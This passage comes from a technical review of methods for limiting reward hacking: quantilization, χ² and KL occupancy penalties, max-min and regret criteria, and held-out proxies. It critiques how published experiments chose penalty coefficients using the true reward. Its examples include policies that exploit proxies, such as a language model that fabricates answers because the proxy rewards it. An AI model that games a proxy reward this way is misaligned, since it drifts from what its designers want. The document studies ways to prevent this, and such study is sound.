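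In the three-answer example, the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by 7 for a fabrication (3 versus −4) and equals it otherwise. The expected gap under the base policy is 0.007.

| q | Limit on the cost, relative to the base policy | Share of fabrications | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.395 |
| 0.4 | 2.5× | 0.25% | 1.005 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10× | 1% | 1.02 | 0.95 |
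| 0.01 | 100× | 10% | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000× | 100% | 3.00 | −4.00 |

The quantilizer's best result, 0.99, is slightly above the best for a χ² penalty, and it does worse than the base policy only when q falls below about 0.008, roughly a fiftieth of the best q. The example is favourable to the quantilizer, as it was to the χ² penalty.

A limit on cost doesn't by itself guarantee an improvement. If the true reward is the proxy minus the hidden cost, the gain in true return is at least

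proxy gain − (1/q − 1) · E₀[C]

so the designer needs an upper limit on the base policy's hidden cost to know whether a given q is worthwhile. This is easier to get from a small sample than r is. If a reviewer checks 300 outputs and finds no fabrications, the base rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, and a 0.1-quantilizer will fabricate at most 10% of the time. The same sample would give an estimated correlation of 1 and a λ of zero. The designer still has to judge how bad a fabrication would be.

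The main assumption is that the base policy's hidden cost is small. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, justifies a similar assumption by arguing that people who specify a reward may forget some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. The post notes that if the assumption holds and nothing else is known about the cost, quantilizing gives the best lower bound on the true value. If the proxy overrates something the base policy does all the time, as in Wahi's second example, the hidden cost is already large, and even a moderate q can double it.

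If a policy quantilizes each step of a longer task separately at q = 0.1, a sequence of three actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base policy, and the limit on cost soon becomes too loose to be useful. Keeping the policy's state-action occupancy to at most 1/q times the base policy's would restore the limit, by the same argument as for a single step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps and a finite number of states and actions. Its algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the task, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation, at least when the environment is small enough to write down in full.

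## When experiments choose settings by the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a formula for λ, but their main results don't use it. They trained policies at many values of λ, measured the true return of each, and used those returns to choose which results to put in the headline table. The table therefore shows how well a penalty can work when λ is well chosen, but not how well it would work for a designer without access to the true reward. They also published the results for all the other values of λ, so readers can see how much the choice mattered.

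### The tuning protocol

The experiments in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and gridworld simulators compared six penalties: KL and χ², each applied to actions, states or state-action pairs. The paper's formula for the χ² coefficient never gives a value above σ, so the experiments used the same seven multiples of σ in every simulator, from 0.01σ to σ. The paper had no formula for KL, and the KL search was wider, with 13 coefficients in traffic and 14 in each of the other simulators. In the gridworld, the KL coefficients ran from 0.016σ to 320σ.

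Each coefficient had five training runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices), for a total of 1,245 runs across the four simulators. The headline table condenses these into 24 results. All but two are the median true return at the coefficient with the highest median for that penalty and simulator. The exceptions are the KL penalties on state occupancy and state-action occupancy in the gridworld, where the table lists 7.07 and 6.86, although the full sweep contains medians of 7.62 and 7.32. Laidlaw and colleagues write in the caption that all the results are for the best coefficient. They also call training on the true reward "impossible in practice" there, but give no such warning about the coefficients.

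The true reward influenced other settings too. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned these mainly so that training would optimise the proxy well and would produce reward hacking when there was no penalty. This is reasonable, since a method for preventing reward hacking can only be tested where reward hacking would otherwise occur. But because they set up the failure deliberately, the results without a penalty are little evidence of how often such failures occur.

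### Whether the comparison is fair

Liu and colleagues were objecting to this protocol when they said that selection by the true return is infeasible in practice. In a talk about the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) presented the theorem as a way to increase the true reward "even without access to it", but the researchers who produced the headline numbers had access to it.

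The protocol has a good defence. Apart from the two gridworld exceptions, every penalty got the same help, so the comparison between penalties is more trustworthy than any single number. Part of the aim was to compare the new penalties with the KL penalty that developers already use, so it makes sense to show each at its best. Selection by the true reward also makes negative results more convincing. In the glucose simulator, none of the 21 coefficients for an action penalty beat the base policy, so no rule for choosing among them could have beaten it either.

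Choosing the coefficient by the true reward can still help one method more than another. A penalty that works only in a narrow range of coefficients gains much more from a perfect choice than one that works at almost any coefficient. KL had the narrower range in the language-model sweep, so this effect probably made it look better than it would in ordinary use. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that χ² is preferable despite this probable advantage for KL.

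The problem is more serious when the true reward is used to choose only one method's settings. Liu and colleagues compared ORPO, at its recommended settings, with their own method, whose main setting they chose by worst-case return. In the gridworld, ORPO had the higher true return, 9.10 against 8.24. When they instead calculated ORPO's coefficient from nine assumed values of r, its true return never exceeded 0.84. So which method does better in the gridworld depends on whether the true reward was used to choose ORPO's coefficient.

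### How much the winner owes to luck

Choosing the highest of several noisy results makes the winner look better than it is, even if the measurements are unbiased. Suppose seven coefficients have the same true return and the errors in their measured returns are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest result will be 1.35 standard errors above the true return. With 14 coefficients, it will be 1.70 standard errors above.

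The median of five runs has a standard error of about 0.54 times the standard deviation between runs. If all coefficients were equally good and as noisy as the winner, the best of seven medians would look about 0.72 standard deviations better than it is, and the best of 14 about 0.91. For the seven coefficients of the state-action χ² penalty, this luck would account for 2% to 4% of the reported gain over the base policy in traffic, glucose and the gridworld, and about 13% in the pandemic simulator.

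Luck matters more when the gain is small or the runs vary a lot. In the glucose simulator, the best KL penalty on actions, with λ = 0.3, gave −73.4 thousand, almost as good as the base policy's −72.6 thousand. The six largest coefficients, from 0.015 to 0.6, gave −84.1, −98.3, −88.6, −82.1, −73.4 and −88.6 thousand, with no clear trend. Their average, −85.9 thousand, is probably a better guide to what a designer would get. The best result alone makes this penalty look harmless, but it usually left the patient worse off than the base policy did.

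Something similar happened in the pandemic simulator, where the best KL penalty on actions scored −12.20, slightly above the base policy's −12.26. Scores for the six largest coefficients averaged −12.32, and chance variation would be expected to bring the best of the six to about −12.23. Laidlaw and colleagues rightly do not count the difference from the base policy as an improvement.

The larger KL grids could have given KL an advantage over χ² of at most about 0.35 standard errors. The real advantage is probably smaller, because many of the KL coefficients were far too weak to give the best result. An advantage for KL also can't explain why χ² did better.

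Grid size also affects the comparison between occupancy and action penalties. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that occupancy penalties did better in all four simulators, but they tested two versions, state-only and state-action. With χ², the best occupancy result was therefore chosen from 14 settings and the best action result from seven. This hardly matters in glucose or the gridworld, where the differences are large. In traffic, the state-only version did worse than the action penalty, and the state-action version did better by only 0.14 thousand, about twice the standard error of the difference.

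Another drawback of selecting by the median is that up to two of the five runs can fail without affecting it. In traffic, the best KL penalty on state occupancy had a median of −1.34 thousand and a standard deviation of 25.30 thousand. Four good runs and one that blocked the ramp would produce a spread of that size. The next larger coefficient had a slightly lower median, −1.47 thousand, but a standard deviation of only 0.20 thousand, and almost any designer would prefer it. The language-model experiment had the same problem. At the KL coefficient with the best median, one of the five trained models won only 12% of comparisons with the base policy, whereas all five won more than half at the best χ² coefficient.

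### What a fixed rule would have earned

The χ² grid used the same multiples of σ in every environment, so the published results show the true return a designer would have obtained by choosing one multiple in advance. The table gives the median true returns for the state-action penalty, with those above the base policy's in bold. Traffic and glucose returns are in thousands.

| λ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
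|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.02σ | −58.21 | **−11.17** | −127.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05σ | −54.35 | **−11.65** | −93.3 | **9.04** |
| 0.1σ | **−1.35** | **−12.02** | **−55.2** | **9.16** |
| 0.2σ | **−1.15** | **−12.18** | **−47.5** | **9.17** |
| 0.5σ | **−1.38** | −12.34 | **−50.9** | **8.61** |
| 1σ | **−1.85** | **−12.20** | −113.3 | **7.99** |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

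A designer who always used 0.2σ would have matched the headline result in traffic, glucose and the gridworld. In the pandemic simulator, they would have gained 0.08 over the base policy instead of 1.09, and 0.08 is well within the variation between runs. So the headline result there depends almost entirely on using the true reward to choose the setting.

The 0.1σ row also beats the base policy in every environment, but only when compared by median. In traffic, its standard deviation was 30.28 thousand, which suggests that two of the five runs blocked the ramp.

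0.2σ stands out only because the table shows true returns. The formula gives 0.2σ when r = 0.98, and few designers would assume such a high correlation without evidence. A fairer test is to choose the multiple using three of the simulators and apply it to the fourth. Each multiple's score is its gain over the base policy as a share of the best gain in that simulator, averaged over the three simulators. This selects 0.2σ whichever simulator is left out, so the fairer test gives the same results as the table's 0.2σ row. The choice is close only when glucose is left out, where 0.2σ averages 0.69 and 0.1σ averages 0.68. Using 0.1σ in glucose would still have beaten the base policy comfortably.

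This is encouraging for designers who have simulators with known true rewards but must train a policy elsewhere. However, four simulators are a small sample, and the same research group used the same training algorithm in all of them. The gridworld's base policy is also unusual. Laidlaw and colleagues trained it on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so staying close to it is more useful than staying close to an ordinary base policy.

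The language-model experiment suggests that 0.2σ does not transfer to every setting. Its χ² grid implies a σ of about 0.8, so 0.2σ would be about 0.16. The coefficients on either side of 0.16 gave results very close to the base policy's, so a designer who used 0.2σ would have gained almost nothing. The best coefficient was about 0.001σ. The two cases aren't strictly comparable, because this experiment penalised χ² itself and ORPO penalises its square root.

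The same exercise also tests the other penalties without using the true reward to select a coefficient. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, no policy trained with a χ² penalty on actions beat the base policy at any multiple of σ. The preference for occupancy penalties in those simulators therefore doesn't depend on how the coefficient was chosen.

The comparison between KL and χ² is less one-sided. A KL penalty on state-action occupancy stopped beating the base policy in glucose between 0.6σ and 1.2σ, and started beating it in the gridworld between 0.8σ and 1.6σ, so at best a very narrow range of multiples would have worked in both. But a KL penalty on state occupancy did well at similar multiples in all four simulators. At 1.2σ to 1.6σ (the grids don't line up exactly), it gave −1.47 in traffic, −10.24 in the pandemic simulator, −59.0 in glucose and 7.62 in the gridworld. That is much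 better than the 0.2σ rule in the pandemic simulator and worse in the other three. This range also comes from looking at the true returns, so it needs testing in new environments as much as 0.2σ does.

### Too weak or too strong

Setting the penalty too weak usually does much more harm than setting it too strong. In traffic, making the state-action χ² penalty four times weaker than 0.2σ lowers the true return by 53 thousand, while making it five times stronger lowers it by only 0.7 thousand. In the gridworld, a penalty of 0.02σ gives the robot a return of 0.60, far below the base policy's, while a penalty of σ still improves on the base policy by more than 2. In the pandemic simulator, the weakest penalty more than doubles the losses, and the strongest makes almost no difference.

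Glucose is the exception. At σ, the return was −113.3 thousand, worse than at 0.05σ and far below the base policy's. The standard deviation between runs was also large, at 32.8 thousand. A state-only penalty with the same coefficient gave −57.1 thousand, so a strong penalty need not reduce the return this much in this simulator. Discriminator errors may again be part of the cause, since a larger λ multiplies them too.

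For a designer with no evidence about r, these results support a fairly strong penalty, but one weaker than σ. For example, a penalty of 0.5σ beat the base policy in three simulators, and the difference was within the noise in the fourth. The formula gives 0.5σ at r = 0.87, which is a more ordinary assumption than 0.98.

### A replication at the formula's coefficients

Liu and colleagues' runs at the formula's coefficients, described earlier, are a partial replication because they used the base policies from the published ORPO code. The coefficients range from 0.99σ down to 0.44σ, so they don't include 0.2σ. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ORPO would need a wider search in practice.

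Their base policies also scored differently from the originals. In traffic, the base return was −1,004 in their tests and −2,280 in Laidlaw and colleagues'. The next table therefore gives each result's change from its own base policy as a percentage of the absolute value of that policy's return.

| Environment | Original, 0.5σ | Replication, 0.44σ | Original, 1σ | Replication, 0.99σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
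| Traffic | +39% | +33% | +19% | −6% |
| Pandemic | −1% | 0% | 0% | −2% |
| Glucose | +30% | +36% | −56% | −13% |
| Gridworld | +47% | −98% | +36% | −92% |

The results agree reasonably well in the first three simulators, particularly at the smaller coefficient. In glucose, both groups found a large improvement at about half of σ and reward hacking at σ. In the gridworld, the mismatch noted earlier at r = 0.1 extends across the whole range. Liu and colleagues' nine coefficients all gave true returns between 0.11 and 0.84, whereas the original sweep gave 8.61 and 7.99 over the same range.

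Differences between random seeds can't explain this, since the original standard deviations were about 0.2. The replication could also run ORPO successfully in the gridworld, since it reached 9.10 at the recommended settings. The low returns resemble the original results at 0.01σ and 0.02σ, which were 0.53 and 0.60, so something may have made the penalty in these runs much weaker than its coefficient implies. The policies' behaviour fits this explanation. At r = 0.9, the robot spent 3.2% of its time in state-action pairs that never appeared in samples from the base policy, compared with 0.025% at the recommended settings. Rerunning both versions of the code with the same λ would show whether this explanation is right.

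In the traffic results, the true return dropped from −689 to −1,109 when λ fell by 4%, from 0.000191 to 0.000183. That drop is larger than the whole improvement over the base policy. Liu and colleagues reported standard deviations below 2, while Laidlaw and colleagues' were nearly 300 in the same range of λ. Liu and colleagues describe their figures as averages over five random seeds, but their list of training settings gives a single seed, 0. If their standard deviations reflect repeated tests of one trained policy, then each coefficient had only one training run, and the drop may be ordinary variation between runs.

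These doubts limit what we can conclude from the earlier finding that ORPO did worse than the base policy in 21 of 36 cases. Nine of those cases come from the gridworld, and seven come from the pandemic simulator, where most of the differences were small. The replication still shows that the formula can fail in practice, but it is weaker evidence of how often it fails.

### The same dispute in other fields

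Researchers have argued over the same practice in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded data because trying things out would be expensive or dangerous. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that researchers nevertheless chose settings for existing methods by running each trained policy in the real environment. The paper found that results depended heavily on the settings, and that the right algorithm, combined with a careful method of estimating returns from the recorded data, made it possible to pick a policy close to the best one available.

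Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replied that estimating returns from recorded data often involves training another model, which has settings of its own. They call this a "chicken-and-egg situation" and propose a selection method without such settings. The method worked on Atari games, but they had to combine it with one of the older estimators for tasks with continuous actions. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that most papers in the field still avoided the problem and reported results for the best settings.

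This work is of limited help when only a proxy reward is available, because the recorded data in offline reinforcement learning normally include the reward the designer cares about. The difficulty there is that the data don't cover everything a new policy might do. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction. With only proxy rewards in the data, even a perfect estimator would rank policies by proxy return, so choosing the top-ranked policy would mean choosing the weakest penalty.

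The closer parallel is domain generalisation, where a model learns from several sources of data, such as a few hospitals, and must then work on a source it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method without a strategy for choosing its settings "remains incomplete". It still accepts selection on the test data as a way to evaluate incomplete methods, provided that researchers disclose it and limit how often they consult the test data.

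Choosing settings with the test data can greatly inflate published results. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour helps to predict the answer in training but misleads the model in the test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that most of the reported gains on Colored MNIST disappeared when researchers stopped choosing settings this way. The clinical study kept one source of data solely for choosing settings, much as a designer could keep one simulator with a known true reward.

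*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures how much accuracy improves when settings are chosen on the test data instead of ordinary validation data. The improvement shrank when the same settings had to serve several test sources, because fitting several is harder than fitting one. By the same measure, selection by the true reward added nothing to the state-action χ² results in traffic, glucose and the gridworld, and added 1.01 in the pandemic simulator, if the alternative is the 0.2σ chosen on the other three.

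### What papers could report

*RAMBO-RL* (2022), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, handles the problem simply, by reporting results both with settings chosen by running policies in the environment and with settings chosen by a rule that needs only the recorded data. The rule takes the average value that the trained model predicts, adds the variance of that average over the last 100 training iterations, and picks the settings with the lowest total. Choosing in the environment gave better results, and the difference shows how much performance a user without access to it would lose.

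A paper on reward hacking could do the same by printing two columns of results, one for the coefficient that does best on the true reward, labelled as such, and one for a coefficient fixed before anyone looked at the true returns. The fixed coefficient might come from the formula with a stated value of r, or from a different set of environments. A designer could use the gap between the columns to judge how much of the improvement to expect.

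Papers should report the full sweep alongside both columns, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, and should also give the number of coefficients tried for each method and the number of runs that ended below the base policy. In the traffic experiments, that last number would have shown that some of the best medians came from sets of runs that included a blocked ramp.

Researchers can also remove the effect of luck by choosing the coefficient with one set of seeds and reporting results from another. For a χ² penalty in one simulator, this would add five runs to the 35 in the sweep. But a designer without true rewards still could not choose the coefficient this way, so the column for the fixed coefficient would still be necessary.

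## Choosing by the worst reward consistent with the proxy

The correlation r doesn't determine the true reward, so Liu and colleagues train against the worst reward consistent with r. Their method, *max-min* optimisation, searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return. They also use this return to choose r without any true rewards.

### The worst-case return

With both rewards rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one under the base policy, and with Z (the gain in proxy return) and χ² defined as before, the worst-case return is

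r · Z − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Z²)

The first term is the part of the proxy gain that carries over to every reward in the set. The second is the most that the rest of the true reward could subtract from it.

A short derivation shows why Z² appears under the root:

1. Split the true reward into t = r · p + e, where p is the proxy. Under the base policy, e has mean zero, variance 1 − r² and no correlation with p.

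2. Split the change in occupancy, μ/μ₀ − 1, in the same way. Its mean square under the base policy is χ². The part proportional to the proxy is Z · p, which leaves a remainder with mean square χ² − Z².

3. Since e is uncorrelated with p, only the remainder can change its average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at least −√(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Z²), and it equals this limit when e points in exactly the opposite direction to the remainder.

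The formula is therefore exact, meaning that some reward with the assumed correlation gives the policy this return. In the earlier example with behaviours A, B and C, replacing B with A has a worst-case return of −0.41 standard deviations, which equals the loss of 1/3 under the "other possible true reward" in that example.

The base policy has Z = 0 and χ² = 0, so its worst-case return is zero. Under the same conditions as in the earlier theorem, a policy with a positive worst-case return is certain to beat the base policy.

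### Comparison with the ORPO bound

For a policy with Z = 0.8 and χ² = 1, and a proxy with r = 0.8, the max-min formula guarantees a gain of 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 standard deviations. The bound behind ORPO, proved by Laidlaw and colleagues, guarantees (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25.

Both expressions become positive at the break-even correlation r*, which is 0.6 here, so the two bounds certify the same policies. The max-min bound differs only in guaranteeing a larger gain. Because the max-min formula is exact, no other formula based on r, Z and χ² could certify more policies.

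Dividing the worst-case return by r gives an objective that looks more like a penalised proxy return:

Z − [ √(1 − r²) / r ] · √(χ² − Z²)

The max-min coefficient in square brackets falls from 9.95 at r = 0.1 to 1.73 at r = 0.5 and 0.48 at r = 0.9. ORPO's coefficient, in units of σ, falls only from 0.995 to 0.436 over the same range. The assumed r should therefore matter much more for max-min, although the two coefficients multiply different penalties. The max-min penalty is zero, whatever the coefficient, for a policy that changes each response's probability in proportion to its proxy reward, because χ² = Z² for such a policy.

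In the three-answer example, the max-min policy gives the helpful answer 99.3% of the time, the fabrication 0.7% of the time and never the evasive answer. Any assumed r from 0.1 to 0.99 leads to this policy. Its true return is 0.96 and its guaranteed gain is 0.57, compared with 0.93 and 0.40 under ORPO's rule at r = 0.90. In tasks with many steps, the environment limits which occupancies a policy can reach, so such a penalty-free route may not exist.

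### Training and results

Training follows the same loop as ORPO, with a discriminator that estimates e^d, the ratio of the two occupancies. In the adjusted reward, the penalty on a state-action pair is proportional to

e^d − 1 − Z · p

Suppose Z = 0.8 and the policy visits a pair three times as often as the base policy does. This quantity is 2 if the pair's proxy reward is average (p = 0), but only 0.4 if its proxy reward is two standard deviations above average (p = 2), because the proxy gain then accounts for most of the change.

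Liu and colleagues train the discriminator for longer, which raised the time for one glucose run from about 7 hours to 37. At that rate, testing nine values of r once each would take two weeks on their single graphics card. The table gives their true returns at the values of r they chose.

| Environment | r | Base policy | ORPO | Max-min | Linear max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −675 |
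| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −9.90 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | – |
| Gridworld | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | – |

Max-min beat the base policy in all five environments. ORPO did better in three of them, but it used settings that its developers had tuned on the true reward.

Max-min had a much better worst-case return than ORPO in traffic (−268 against −19,600) and the pandemic simulator (−63 against −5.3 million). But in the gridworld, ORPO with the longer discriminator training did better than max-min (−1.09 against −1.37). These figures again leave out state-action pairs that never appeared under the base policy. Liu and colleagues argue that max-min is still more robust in the gridworld because it visits such pairs 0.001% of the time, compared with 0.003% for ORPO. This would outweigh ORPO's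 advantage only if an unseen pair were about 13,500 standard deviations worse than average.

None of the worst-case returns for max-min is positive, even at the chosen r, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improves on the base policy, although all of them did. The base policy scores zero by the same formula, so a designer who strictly maximised worst-case return would have kept it every time. Training should have found a policy at least as good as the base policy on the max-min objective, especially in traffic, glucose and the pandemic simulator, where it started from the base policy. The negative scores must come from errors in estimating the objective or failures to optimise it.

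### When the reward features are known

The set of all rewards with correlation r includes many absurd ones. In traffic, it could include a reward for one exact combination of speeds and positions. The *linear max-min* method rules these out by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. The weights are unknown but can't be negative, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad.

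The worst weights have no simple formula. The algorithm first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable under the base policy, a step called whitening. Then, in each round, it solves a small optimisation problem for the weights and trains the policy against the resulting reward. Whitening works only if the base policy's behaviour varies enough to distinguish the features.

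The algorithm applies the rule against negative weights after whitening, when each feature is a mixture of the original ones. It can therefore train against a reward that the designer meant to exclude. For example, if two features have variance one and correlation 0.6, weights of 0 and 1 on the whitened features correspond to weights of about −0.40 and 1.19 on the originals.

The main benefit of the linear method is a stronger guarantee. When Liu and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of the proxy's own features, the linear policy's worst-case return was 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator, both above the base policy's zero. The ordinary max-min policies scored −0.06 and −1.11 on the same test.

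The guarantee depends on having the right features. With the true reward's features, which include commute time in the traffic simulator and political cost in the pandemic simulator, the worst-case returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Missing features are a common reason for reward hacking, so a designer should be wary of a guarantee that assumes none is missing. Even so, the linear policies had higher true returns than ordinary max-min in both simulators.

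Liu and colleagues also say the worst weights show where the proxy is vulnerable. For the finished linear policy in traffic, the weights were 0.64 for speed, 0.07 for acceleration and 0.76 for the gap between cars, so a designer would focus on the gap. During training, however, acceleration had the largest weight and the weight on the gap settled near zero. Differences in scaling may explain the conflict, but a designer would need to resolve it before changing the proxy.

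Evidence for the linear method comes only from these two simulators. The glucose and language-model proxies each have a single feature, and the gridworld reward doesn't divide neatly into features.

### Selecting r by worst-case return

To choose r, Liu and colleagues trained a max-min policy at each of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, calculated each policy's worst-case return at the r used to train it, and chose the r with the highest result. In the gridworld, however, they used r = 0.4, even though in their full results r = 0.2 has the best worst-case return, −0.72, and r = 0.4 ranks seventh of nine. r = 0.4 also has the highest true return of the nine. Counting unseen behaviour, which is much rarer at r = 0.4, could justify the choice, but only if such behaviour is assumed to be at least 300 standard deviations worse than average.

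The next table applies the stated rule in all four simulators. It also applies the rule to ORPO policies, because the published grid includes their worst-case returns, with λ calculated from the same values of r. All figures are true returns.

| Environment | Base policy | Max-min, selected | Max-min, best in grid | ORPO, selected | ORPO, best in grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 | −733 | −1,064 | −670 |
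| Pandemic | −12.01 | −11.01 | −11.01 | −12.02 | −11.45 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −48.2 | −33.3 | −88.1 | −50.9 |
| Gridworld | 5.96 | 7.79 | 8.24 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In every simulator, the rule chose a max-min policy that beat the base policy, although only 13 of the 36 policies in the grid did. Choosing r at random would have succeeded in all four simulators about 1.4% of the time. The rule also came close to the best true return everywhere except glucose. The glucose shortfall may be exaggerated, because the best result there, −33.3, is well above the −43.4 that Laidlaw and colleagues obtained by training directly on the true reward.

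The same rule failed for ORPO. In traffic and glucose it selected policies that did worse than the base policy, although much better ones were available. In the pandemic simulator it selected one that matched the base policy, and in the gridworld every ORPO policy in this sweep did badly. So a high worst-case return relative to other trained policies isn't reliable evidence of a high true return.

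The rule also has a basic flaw in that it favours larger values of r. Each value defines a different set of possible true rewards, and the worst case is usually less severe when r is larger. The same policy can therefore score better just because the designer assumes a better proxy. If the grid included r = 1, the set would contain only the proxy, the worst-case return would be Z, and selecting the highest score would tend to favour unpenalised training on the proxy. Stopping the grid at 0.9 avoids this extreme case but doesn't remove the bias. In glucose, for example, the rule chose 0.9, the largest value available, although 0.8 had the better true return. If the actual correlation there were 0.5, a good score at r = 0.9 would be the worst case over a set of rewards that doesn't include the true one.

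### Comparing policies at the same r

Scoring every policy against the same set of rewards is fairer. Liu and colleagues give the numbers for four of their gridworld policies, and the base policy's row can be calculated from the formula.

| Policy | True return | Worst case, r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at r = 0.1 | 0.13 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 |
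| Trained at r = 0.4 | 8.24 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| Trained at r = 0.7 | 0.16 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 |
| Trained at r = 0.9 | 0.37 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 |
| Base policy | 5.96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who compared the trained policies at r = 0.1 or r = 0.4 would choose the one that waters almost no tomatoes. At r = 0.9 they would choose the best policy in the grid, and at r = 0.7 the two are nearly tied. The fairer comparison still depends on knowing r, and it can lead the designer to a policy far worse than the base policy unless the base policy is also a candidate.

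The table also contains direct evidence that training did not fully optimise worst-case return. The policy trained at r = 0.4 should have the highest worst-case return at r = 0.4, but the policy trained at r = 0.1 does better there.

Leaving out unseen behaviour can also change the ranking. The first policy spends 0.14% of its time in state-action pairs that never appeared under the base policy, compared with 0.001% for the second. If the average reward in those pairs were below about −185 standard deviations, the second policy would rank higher at r = 0.4. This omission is the weakest part of the criterion, since a policy can hack a reward by finding behaviour that the base policy never shows. A designer could reduce the problem by setting a lowest plausible reward and assigning it to every unseen pair. Liu and colleagues describe this calculation for the gridworld but don't choose a value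 for the lowest reward.

In continuous environments, a pair counts as unseen only when the discriminator's output becomes infinite. A discriminator that misses rare behaviour would therefore make the estimated worst-case return too high.

In the traffic experiment, the policy trained at r = 0.3 had a better worst-case return at every r, and a better true return, than the policies trained at 0.5 and 0.9. This supports the criterion, but no values of Z and χ² in the formula can produce all four of that policy's reported worst-case returns, which are −2,795, −268, −82 and −22 at r = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Since Z and χ² don't depend on the assumed r, the returns at r = 0.1 and 0.9 determine both, and the formula then gives about −2,390 at r = 0.3 instead of −268. The gridworld figures do fit the formula closely, perhaps because the gridworld is small enough to count visits directly instead of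 estimating them with a discriminator.

### Whether a moderate r is a safe default

From these gridworld and traffic results, Liu and colleagues conclude that someone with no knowledge of r could start with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4. But in their other two simulators, max-min with r = 0.4 did worse than the base policy, scoring −19.21 against −12.01 in the pandemic simulator and −113.5 thousand against −79.7 thousand in glucose. Only values of 0.7 and above beat the base policy in those two simulators, and only 0.3 and 0.4 did so in traffic, so no single r beat it in all four.

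They attribute the poor results at small r to excessive caution, but errors in the estimated occupancy ratios are a more likely cause. At r = 0.1, the coefficient of 9.95 may magnify these errors until they outweigh the proxy reward. A cautious policy should stay close to the base policy and earn about the same return, yet max-min earned −1,428 in traffic, −18.48 in the pandemic simulator and −169.3 thousand in glucose, all much worse than the base policy. If magnified errors are the cause, a designer who assumes a low r to be safe may get a less safe policy, and more accurate ratios would help more than a different r.

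### Minimising regret over r

Liu and colleagues suggest another way to handle an unknown r, which they haven't tested. Write J_r(π) for the worst-case return of policy π at correlation r. The *regret* of π at r is the gap between its worst-case return and the best that any policy could achieve at that r:

Regret(π, r) = max over π* of J_r(π*) − J_r(π)

The designer would choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all plausible values of r. This partly corrects the bias towards larger r, because regret doesn't count the increase in score that every policy could get from assuming a better proxy.

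The range of r still matters. In the three-answer example, the policy that fabricates 0.7% of the time is optimal for every r from 0.1 to 0.99, so it has no regret over that range, and its true return is 0.96. Including r = 1 is enough to cause reward hacking, because the proxy would then be the true reward and the best policy would always fabricate. If the designer considers only r = 0.90 and r = 1, the policy with the smallest maximum regret fabricates 30% of the time and has a true return of −0.48.

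The gridworld table allows a rough trial of minimising maximum regret. When regret is measured against the best of the four trained policies at each r, the policy trained at r = 0.1 has the smallest maximum regret, 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the one trained at r = 0.4. The method would therefore select a policy with a true return of 0.13 over one with 8.24. If the base policy were included, it would have no regret at any r, and the designer would keep it. Four policies are too few to judge the method, but the trial shows that any errors in the worst-case returns also affect the regrets it compares.

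A proper test would require the best achievable worst-case return at every r, and the existing training procedure doesn't find it reliably. Liu and colleagues identify occupancy estimation as the main obstacle and suggest looking for a way to update the policy without it. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also propose a regret criterion for a reward that is only a proxy for human utility. They describe the uncertainty with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one probability distribution must shift to match another. A designer using their approach must therefore choose a distance instead of a range of correlations.

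## Held-out proxies

To use worst-case returns, a designer has to assume a correlation r and estimate occupancy ratios that are hard to measure. A designer with a second proxy can avoid both by training against one proxy and using the other, held out of training, to decide how weak the penalty can be.

### The procedure

1. Train a policy against the training proxy for each candidate λ, or save policies at intervals during a single run.
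2. Run every policy, and the base policy, on the same fresh prompts or starting states.
3. Score the results with the held-out proxy and average them for each policy.
4. Keep the policy with the highest average, or the base policy if nothing beats it.

The prompts should be the same for every policy because a proxy may score some prompts higher regardless of the response. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that these differences cancel when the candidates share a prompt.

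A held-out score can peak at a useful coefficient, unlike the training score. In the earlier example with evasive, helpful and fabricated answers, a fabrication scores 3 under the training proxy but has a true reward of −4. The table shows which KL coefficient a held-out proxy would select, depending on how it scores a fabrication, if it scores the other two answers correctly. The base policy's true return is 0.395.

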